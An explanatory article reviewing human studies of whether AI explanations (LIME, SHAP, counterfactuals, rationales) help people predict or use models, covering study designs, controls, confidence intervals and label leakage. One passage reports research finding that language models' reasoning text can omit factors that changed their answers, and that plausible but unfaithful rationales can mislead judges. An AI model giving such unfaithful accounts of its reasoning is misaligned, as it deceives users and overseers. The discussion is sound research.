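# How reliable are human studies of whether AI explanations help people?

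## What does it mean to test whether an explanation helps?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for a machine-learning model's outputs. An explanation is any information about why a model produced an output, such as highlighted words, a few similar cases or a written reason. The task model is the model being explained. Researchers have published thousands of papers on explanations. Far fewer papers test with people whether the explanations help, and the researchers who run these tests do not all mean the same thing by "help".

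Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. The model recommends refusing one, and a bar chart beside the recommendation shows credit history and income as the most important factors. Whether the chart helps depends on who is using it. It helps a loan officer if she catches more of the model's mistakes with it. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, and an auditor may only care whether the model uses marital status. Each of these needs a different test, and the same chart could pass one and fail another.

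Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested whether explanations helped people make better loan decisions. They recruited 288 people online, and each accepted or rejected eight loan requests, with a small bonus for every correct decision. One group saw only the applicant's details. Another also saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy, and four more groups saw all this plus one kind of explanation. The researchers expected explanations shown as bar charts to help most, but the charts did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Examples of altered applications seemed to help in follow-up analyses, although participants rated them harder to understand than the charts. Researchers who only asked participants which explanation was clear might therefore have chosen a different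 one than researchers who counted correct decisions.

### Kinds of explanation

The bar chart is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies and found that this was the most common kind of explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known way of producing the scores. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

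LIME treats the task model as a sealed box. To explain one output, it makes many altered copies of the input (for a text, by removing words at random), runs the task model on every copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers. Copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *f* is the task model, *x* the input to explain, *z* an altered copy, *z′* the same copy written as a list of which words are present, and π a weight that shrinks with distance from *x*. A cap on the number of words in *g* keeps it short enough to read. The weights in *g* are the explanation, and they describe the task model only in the neighbourhood of this one input. SHAP, the other method that turns up constantly in this literature, treats the input's features as players in a cooperative game and credits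 each with its contribution to the result. When the scores belong to the pixels of an image, researchers usually draw them as a heatmap, or saliency map.

Other explanations work by comparison. An example-based explanation shows similar cases. Cau and Spano's version showed the three past applications closest to the current one, with the AI's prediction for each. A prototype is a typical member of a class, such as a typical approved application. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that they would have got it with an income of £45,000.

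Counterfactuals look easy to understand, but people may read too much into them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that she would have got a loan with $14,000. She might plan to save for two years and reapply. But by then she will be 34 and her income may have changed, and with a complex model, those changes could mean that $14,000 is no longer enough.

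Concept-based explanations use familiar ideas, such as objects or shapes, instead of raw pixels or columns. An image model's answer "zebra" might come with the concept "stripes". Finally, a rationale explains an answer in ordinary sentences. For *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a letter refusing a loan mainly because of its length, which was 48 months compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. The letter agreed completely with the underlying SHAP scores in values, signs and ranking, but that doesn't show whether the scores were faithful to the credit model. Language models also write rationales for their own answers, and then there may be no scores to compare them with.

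### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, developers might train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a task model. The generator learns to write similar explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to how the task model works. If a judge reads such an explanation beside a prediction of reoffending and takes it for the model's real reasoning, its plausibility makes it more harmful.

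The same problem applies to the reasoning text that today's language models write before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that this text can leave out factors that changed the answer, and that models can learn to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately.

Conversely, a faithful explanation that looks absurd can be very valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted it and how they thought it worked. At first, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow. After they saw the same photographs with the influential regions highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanation was useful because it showed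 students that the classifier had a bad reason for answering "wolf". However, everyone saw the plain photographs first, and no group saw them again without the highlighting, so part of the change may have come from looking twice.

An explanation can also be faithful but of little use to the person who receives it. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons", and lenders commonly take these from the top of a SHAP or LIME list. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) examined what an applicant could do with such a list. On one credit dataset with a simple model, 77.3% of SHAP lists and 92.7% of LIME lists contained no single feature that the applicant could change to reverse the refusal. For 59% of refused applicants no such feature existed, so no list could have included one. The other 41% had at least one, but only 22.7% of all refused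 applicants received a SHAP list that included one. The listed reasons may have been genuine, and an auditor might have found them informative, but they gave applicants little help in getting a loan.

An explanation's usefulness is how much it improves what a particular person can do, compared with having no explanation. It depends on the reader as well as the explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI's decisions on raising credit-card limits. The participants generally read the explanation charts correctly, but when a question went beyond the charts, they often made up an answer without noticing. Some thought the shape of a curve measured how important a feature was, when it showed how the score would change as that feature varied. Further explanations did not reliably correct this mistake.

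*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the correctness of an explanation, its term for faithfulness, from the user's understanding. Both are hard to measure. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect checks that rest on different assumptions. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem. One proposed test uses prediction because, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This test is attractive because researchers can count correct predictions. With human observers, though, a failed prediction could mean that the explanation was bad or that the reader misunderstood a good one.

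### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced much of the vocabulary for these tests and sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, or a homework-hint system is judged by pupils' later test results. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted the explanation to be compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a person would have helped.

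A human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task, usually with lay participants in place of specialists. Cau and Spano's experiment is one example. Its participants averaged 1.8 on a five-point scale of experience with loan approval, and no actual loan depended on their answers. Simplifying makes recruitment cheaper and gives the researcher more control over the conditions. But the simplified task, called a proxy task, differs from the decision that the explanation is meant to support. Rong and colleagues warn that even slight differences between the two may make the findings useless for the real setting.

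A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program scores the explanation by some formal property, such as how few features it mentions or how much the model's output changes when the program deletes the highlighted words. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once human experiments had validated the kind of model or explanation in question, though they also allowed it for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical. The first condition is easy to forget, but it means that an automatic score for "interpretability" depends on earlier human studies for its credibility.

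### What participants do

When people do take part, researchers mostly give them one of four jobs. In the loan case they would look like this:

| Test | What the participant does | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts whether the model will approve a new application | The prediction matches the model's output |
| Counterfactual simulation | Sees an application and the model's output, then predicts the output after the income rises by £5,000 | The prediction matches the model's new output |
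| Decision task | Decides whether to grant the loan, with the model's recommendation in view | The decision is correct |
| Rating | Scores the explanation for clarity, trust or usefulness, or picks the better of two | A high score, or frequent selection |

Both simulation tests score a participant's answers against the model's output, even when the model is wrong. If the model would approve an applicant who is very unlikely to repay, "approve" is the correct answer. The tests measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model, and a person could score well on them while making poor lending decisions. Definitions vary slightly between papers. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation, the participant sees the output instead of predicting it, and must say what to change in the input to get a different one.

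In Baer and colleagues' forward simulation experiment, 200 people looked at line charts with highlighted stretches and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each chart A or B. For the first 20 charts, participants learned the AI's answer after each guess. They got no feedback on the next 20, and only those 20 counted towards the score. The charts were artificial so that nobody could fall back on outside knowledge, since people's existing beliefs can distort their answers through belief bias and confirmation bias. Prediction tests are also vulnerable to label leakage, in which the explanation gives away the output.

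Decision tasks let researchers look separately at the AI's mistakes. Cau and Spano told participants that the AI was about 83% accurate, but deliberately chose eight requests, three of which it got wrong. They wanted to see who would follow the AI even when it was wrong, which is called overreliance.

Ratings are quick to collect but hard to interpret. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) gave participants 32 scenarios in which a bank official gives a customer feedback on a loan application, and asked them to choose the more useful of two pieces of feedback in each. Their choices are evidence of what looks useful to an onlooker. Testing whether the feedback is useful to customers would require observing what they do with it.

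### Control conditions, designs and confidence intervals

To test whether an explanation helps, a study needs a control condition in which people do the same task without it. Cau and Spano had two, one without any AI and one with the AI's recommendation but no explanation. The second matters more here because people who see a recommendation and an explanation may do better than people who see neither just because the recommendation is good. Rong and colleagues add that a study that only compares explanations with each other can't show whether the best one is better than no explanation. Some researchers also include a placebo, such as randomly generated highlighting.

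In a between-participants design, each person experiences one condition and the researcher compares groups, while in a within-participants design, each person experiences every condition. A within-participants design needs fewer people because everyone serves as their own comparison, but participants learn as they go and may carry that learning into later conditions. In Rong and colleagues' survey, slightly over 55% of the studies used a between-participants design, around 30% used a within-participants design, and about 15% mixed the two. Researchers often have to use a within-participants design when participants are scarce. One such study in the survey had five radiologists, while a between-participants study of lay people had 1,250. Cau and Spano used a mixed design, in which each person saw only one form of assistance but both confident and unconfident AI predictions.

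A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimated difference between groups is, given the limited sample. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true difference. If 60 of 100 people decide correctly without an explanation and 66 of another 100 decide correctly with one, the gain is six percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly minus 7 to plus 19. These results are consistent with an explanation that is harmful, useless or very helpful. With 1,000 people per group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 2 to 10, and a reader could be fairly confident that the explanation helps.

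The same arithmetic applies to Cau and Spano's result for the bar charts. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they set a strict threshold, which corresponds to a 99% interval. Compared with no AI, the charts and the recommendation together multiplied the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 1.4, and the 99% interval implied by their published figures runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. "No significant improvement" here is consistent with anything from a slight loss to a doubling of the odds, so it is far from proof that the charts do nothing.

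### How rare human tests are

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often researchers run any such test. The team worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included such an evaluation, or 0.7% of all the papers on explainable AI.

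The figure is almost certainly too low. The filter searched only titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "human" or "user" to come just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The phrase "user study", probably the most common name for this kind of research, does not match, and neither do "participants" or "survey" on their own. The filter would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text, and nobody read the roughly 18,000 papers it rejected. Rong and colleagues, whose search terms included "user study" and "participant", found 97 papers from five years of just nine conferences, so 128 from a decade of the entire literature seems too few.

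Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times their estimate, it would be only 7%. They also cite a review by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. The true share depends on which papers are included in the total, and 0.7% is best treated as a minimum. By any of these estimates, most papers on explainable AI include no test with people.

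The existing tests vary in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many collected little more than yes-or-no answers about whether participants found the output explainable, or compared the new explanation with an obviously defective one.

Rong and colleagues classified the 97 papers in their survey by what they measured, and many papers fell into more than one category. They found that 48 measured some aspect of usability, such as satisfaction, mental effort or success in spotting a model's faults. Understanding was measured in 44, trust in 31, and how well the person and the AI performed together in 20. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire or by how often people go along with the model, and the two measures do not always agree.

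Measures of understanding are similarly split. Twenty-two papers asked people how well they felt they understood the model, and 25 tested their understanding with a task such as forward simulation. Only nine did both, so for most of these studies nobody can check whether the participants who felt they understood the model were the ones who could predict its output.

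## How do researchers test whether people can predict a model?

A person can predict a model's output correctly without learning anything from the explanation. The explanation may state the output, or the case may be so easy that the person and the model both get it right. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an experiment to rule out such shortcuts, and later researchers have reused parts of it.

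They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. They dropped two who failed a screening test and one who finished extremely quickly. Ten of the remaining 29 came back for a second test with a new dataset and a new kind of explanation, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses. Some tests used short excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The rest used census records, from which another network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

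Each test covered one of five explanation methods. LIME listed five words or columns with their weights. Anchor gave a rule under which the model would very probably keep its answer, such as "the review contains the word *bittersweet*". Decision Boundary changed the input one step at a time until the output flipped. Prototype showed the most similar typical case that the model had learned. Prototype is a classifier with explanations built in, so participants who saw it predicted a slightly different model from everyone else. Composite combined the other four methods.

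### The forward and counterfactual tests

The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the correct label and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output again on the inputs from phase 2, still without explanations for those inputs.

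The measure of an explanation's usefulness was the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. In the second, they repeated the task on the same items with an explanation of the original prediction. For example, the model had rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. A program swapped some words for similar ones and produced "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which the model also rated as positive. Among participants with LIME or Prototype explanations, three of six answers were correct in the first round and five of six in the second. LIME had marked "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words, and both remained in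 the altered version.

Another item shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. For one positive review, Anchor's rule was that the text contained "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and couldn't help people predict the model's output. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct after people had seen explanations.

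### Four controls

LIME's explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it beside a test item can read off the model's answer. One of several remedies for this label leakage is to explain different items from the ones used in the test, as Hase and Bansal did. In their counterfactual test, they explained the original input but not the altered one.

Their second control was a baseline in which participants saw no explanations. Accuracy was already high in this baseline, at about 70% in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test.

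One control is to balance the test data by whether the model was correct. Suppose a test has 16 film reviews, with four for each combination of true label (positive or negative) and model prediction (positive or negative). A participant who ignores the model and always gives the true label will match it on the eight reviews it got right and miss the eight it got wrong, for a score of 50%. Someone who always answers "positive" will also score 50%. In an ordinary sample, always giving the true label works much better. The film-review model was right about 81% of the time, so a participant who knew nothing about it but could judge reviews perfectly would score about 81%.

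The same reasoning works for participants who sometimes misjudge the review. Let *a* be the share of test items on which the model is right and *r* the chance that the participant recognises the true label. If the participant's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, someone who just gives their own opinion will match the model with probability

$$ar+(1-a)(1-r)$$

With *a* = 0.81 and *r* = 0.9, this is about 75%. With *a* = 0.5, it is 50% whatever *r* is, so skill at the underlying task no longer helps. In the counterfactual test, the model's prediction stayed the same for half of the altered inputs, so a participant who always repeated the original prediction would also score 50%.

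Balancing the items means that participants see a model that is wrong on half of them, when in ordinary use it would be wrong on about one in five. Their accuracy is good for comparing explanations, but it does not estimate how often they would predict the model correctly in ordinary use.

Finally, participants had to answer every item. Suppose an explanation gives a rule that is always correct but covers only 10 of 100 inputs. If people can skip items, they may answer only those 10 and score 100%. If they have to guess on the other 90, they will get about 55 of the 100 right, which is a fairer measure of how much they learned about the model from the rule.

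Earlier experiments had only some of these controls. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 online workers to predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about photographs. Explanations made no significant difference, but practice did. After 50 examples with feedback, workers predicted the model's exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for workers who got no feedback. However, most of the explanation groups saw explanations for the same items they had to predict. The data were also unbalanced, so when the task was to predict whether the model would be right, always answering yes scored 58%.

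In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) also had people guess the model's classification of texts while seeing words highlighted in those same texts, and used random highlighting as the baseline. According to Hase and Bansal, Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 test of Anchor did not balance the data in this way or require an answer to every item.

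Hase and Bansal somewhat overstate how new their controls were. They write that no earlier evaluation had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues had included groups that got the same practice without explanations. Nguyen had also already sampled from the classifier's right and wrong predictions of each class. Hase and Bansal's contribution was to combine all four controls in one experiment.

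### How much did the explanations help?

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations, with the 95% confidence interval as a ± margin. The first two results columns combine both kinds of test and the last two combine both datasets, so each pair covers the same responses, grouped differently.

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
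|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold pass the usual threshold of *p* < .05. LIME gained 11.25 points on census records (*p* = .014), and Prototype gained 9.53 points on counterfactual tests (*p* = .032). Most of the margins of error are 9 points or more, so the other results are weak evidence either way. Composite's result for film reviews, for instance, is compatible with anything from a 7-point loss to a 15-point gain.

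Even the two positive results are weaker than they look, because the table contains 20 comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, one of the 20 would still fall below .05 by chance, on average. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the .05 threshold by the number of comparisons. This gives .0025 for all 20 and .005 for the ten in either pair of columns. Correcting for only the five methods in a single column would still require *p* < .01, and neither result meets that threshold. The best estimate for LIME on census records is still a sizeable gain, but someone would need to repeat the experiment before relying on it.

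The margins are wide despite the 2,166 responses because many of the responses came from the same person, and everyone with the same dataset saw the same items. Hase and Bansal aimed for three full tests of each method on each dataset, then assigned the remaining participants to Composite. A full test had 64 items, so the 179 responses behind LIME's gain may have come from as few as three students.

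Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations, but participants had also had more practice by the later round, and no group repeated the test without explanations. This probably mattered little in the forward test, where the changes for the five methods average almost exactly zero. In the counterfactual test, all five methods gained, by an average of about 6 points. The explanations may have helped because people could see them while answering, as Hase and Bansal suggest for Prototype. But people may also do better at a second attempt, in which case part of Prototype's 9.5-point gain came from practice.

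Hase and Bansal acknowledge another weakness of the forward test. Participants could not look back at the 16 examples while predicting, and some reported that it was hard to remember what they had learned. A good explanation could therefore fail the test because people forgot it.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". If people can tell which explanations are useful, they should predict better after seeing explanations that they rate highly. Hase and Bansal looked for this pattern in the counterfactual test and did not find it. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on census records. Composite explanations were among the highest rated on both datasets but did not clearly improve accuracy on either.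 The researchers note that these results don't prove that ratings and accuracy are unrelated. The data can't rule out a gain of 5 points for each step up in rating, which would be a strong relationship.

### Letting participants experiment with the model

In both of these tests, participants only look at examples the researcher has chosen. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let participants try out their own ideas about the model. Participants had to predict whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. People can tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, while the models were right almost 90% of the time. The researchers chose this task partly because participants would have few firm opinions of their own to confuse with the model's predictions.

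Participants first read a review and guessed the model's verdict. They then saw the verdict and the model's confidence in it, and those in the explanation groups also saw highlighted words. They had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident and, if possible, changed its verdict. They could not change what the review said about the stay, but they could, for example, replace "My husband and I" with "We". The confidence and the highlighting updated as they typed, and on average people made 7.5 edits per review. After every two training reviews, participants did a test review with no highlighting, which put less strain on memory than one long training phase. Each of the 173 participants completed 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews.

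Seven groups of about 25 people took part. Two groups worked with a simple linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and five worked with BERT, an early neural language model. No explanation significantly improved people's predictions. For LIME, the estimated effect was zero, with an interval from −5.5 to +5.4 points. The intervals in Hase and Bansal's study were wider and therefore much less informative.

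However, the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 61% across the groups, about what people would have scored by ignoring the model and judging the reviews themselves. The formula for that strategy predicts about 58% here, with *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6.

The editing task did show differences between the explanations. On the test reviews, people who had trained without explanations lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 9.2 points. The average was 6.1 points for people who had trained with LIME and 10.4 for those who had trained with integrated gradients, another feature attribution method. Neither result was significantly different from that of the group without explanations. The most successful explanation came from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. They highlighted words according to this model's weights and also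 listed the 20 words that it associated most strongly with each verdict. People who had trained with this help lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points and changed its verdict on 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for the group without explanations. The estimated difference between these two groups in how far they lowered BERT's confidence was 14.3 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9, and it would remain significant after any ordinary correction for multiple comparisons.

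Evidence for the linear model's own weights is weaker. Arora and colleagues describe a 3-point advantage on the test reviews as significant, but the interval they give for it, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

The recorded edits also help to explain why LIME failed. With LIME, 67% of first substitutions were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% expected if people had ignored the highlighting. People were following the explanation, but changing those words lowered the model's confidence less than changing the words that the other methods highlighted. A study that recorded only predictions could not have shown whether people ignored the explanation or followed it without being helped.

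Arora and colleagues recommend editing tasks for future studies because people may learn a few of the patterns a model uses without understanding how everything combines. Editing is therefore a more sensitive test, but a narrower one. A person who knows some of the words that BERT associates with fake reviews can edit a review to raise or lower the model's confidence. To predict how BERT will classify a new review, the person has to weigh those words against everything else in the text.

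### When language models explain themselves

When a language model gives a reason for its answer, the reason often implies answers to other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into a measure. They took yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a dataset of questions that need several steps of reasoning, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer and explain them. Language models then wrote ten related questions for each explanation. Three online workers considered each related question and judged whether the explanation implied an answer. They could use common sense to fill gaps, but had to stick to the explanation wherever it was relevant, even if it was false. The researchers discarded any question that the explanation did not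 settle. If *C\** is the set of questions that remain, the explanation's precision is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x')=o(x')\right]$$

where *h(x′)* is the answer that people inferred, *o(x′)* is the model's actual answer, and the bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. A second measure, generality, is higher when the remaining questions differ more from one another. "All birds can fly" settles a wider range of questions than "eagles can fly".

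Average precision was about 80%. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but then said it was not hard to find pork belly there. To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanation (0.01), although people agreed moderately with each other about plausibility (0.39). This is stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal's that people's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them predict the model.

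The 80% accuracy excludes about 41% of the questions, which workers discarded because the explanation did not determine the answer. If people had answered those by tossing a coin, overall accuracy would have been roughly two-thirds. The study also had no baseline because, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only with the explanation.

That paper also criticizes the questions. In one case, a model reasoned that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the related question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a person needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. The paper instead proposes using real cases from a dataset that differ from the original in at most two features, and it tests this approach with AI models as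 predictors.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing baseline and varied how the questions were built. Their 28 volunteers were all students, most of whom used language models often but knew little about explainable AI. The volunteers saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Each time, they chose yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote their reasoning.

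The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of these freely, using a prompt like Chen and colleagues'. The other four came from fixed kinds of change based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how people cooperate in conversation:

| How the follow-up was built | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
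| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses an assumption ("If there were a president instead of a king…") | 36% | 40% |
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word of degree ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model and that the benefit depends on how the questions are built. In their data, explanations gave no benefit on questions written by language models and a gain of about 4 points across the other four kinds.

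Their evidence about people is weak, however. They reported an overall gain of 2 points without a confidence interval. Each phase had 100 answers for each kind of question, 700 in all. A rough calculation that treats those 700 answers as independent gives an interval from about −3 to +7 points, and the differences between kinds of question are even less certain. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, people saw the explanations the second time they were given the same questions, and no group was given the questions twice without explanations. Unlike Hase and Bansal's design, theirs also let participants do fairly well by always repeating the model's original answer. Across the full dataset, adding a fact changed the model's answer only about 35% of the time, so this strategy would score about 65% on those questions.

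Confidence rose far more than accuracy, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The written reasons suggest how this can happen. Explanations helped most when they stated a principle that applied directly to the follow-up question. One volunteer read that a national programme gives free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch at school. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and became convinced that the model would call police work dangerous, but the model did not.

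People may get better at predicting a model without learning about it, because an explanation can contain information about the question that would help predict any competent model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, checked for this using an AI model as the predictor and questions about short passages. Step-by-step reasoning from the language model Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points. The same reasoning improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit had little to do with Llama in particular. A human study could include the same control by showing some participants an explanation from a different model.

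## How can an explanation give away the answer?

Label leakage happens when an explanation reveals the output that participants have to predict. The simplest leak is a displayed number, such as the predicted probability that LIME shows. Deleting the number only partly helps, because the weights that LIME gives to the words of a film review can also reveal the output. If nearly all the weight is on the positive side, the output is probably "positive".

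A rationale can give away the model's answer by stating or implying it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard. The options were "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion", and the model's rationale was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who reads that rationale can tell that the model chose "exhaustion".

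Highlighting parts of a text can give away a model's answer if the highlighted words include it. Reading-comprehension models answer a question by copying a few words from a passage. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) point out in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that an explanation of such a model could highlight those same words. If the question is who voices a cartoon character and the highlighting falls on one actor's name, participants can read the model's answer instead of predicting it.

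Highlighting can also work as a code. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes a trivial explanation that highlights the first word of a text for one output and the second word for the other. Someone who notices the pattern will predict every output correctly, whatever the words mean. Such codes can also arise unplanned. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) analyses systems that train one network to select a few features and another to predict the label from that selection. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training favours short selections, then the best-scoring selector picks at most one feature per input, and its choice encodes the class.

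These codes are hard to detect. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested a metric designed to expose them. On film reviews, coded highlights only ten words long scored 83.7%, high enough to pass as genuine.

Leakage is a problem only when the study hides the model's output from participants. In a decision task like Cau and Spano's, participants already see the model's recommendation.

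### Leaking explanations can still be faithful

An explanation can leak the answer and still be accurate. For example, LIME's display includes a probability from which the reader can see what the model predicted. Good reasons for a conclusion usually point to that conclusion, so even people's own explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in a task where the reader decides whether one sentence follows from another. For this reason, they do not regard leakage as a sign of a bad explanation.

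However, leakage makes the test uninformative. A participant who reads "exhausted" in the explanation can predict "exhaustion" without understanding how the model reached its answer. The statement "the model answered *exhaustion*" would have produced the same score without explaining anything.

Asking people to rate explanations has the same problem. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings from online workers on a five-point scale, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. In their regressions, explanations that did so were rated 0.21 points higher on the commonsense questions and 0.27 higher on the sentence pairs. These differences are small, but the ratings were even more weakly related to overall success at predicting the model.

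### The leakage-adjusted score

Hase and colleagues proposed a score that takes leakage into account. They used a small language model, T5, in place of a human predictor and trained it to predict the task model's outputs. T5 makes three predictions for each item: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone and one from both together. If it is right from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking items, and average the two gains equally:

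$$\text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Bigr),\qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1)$$

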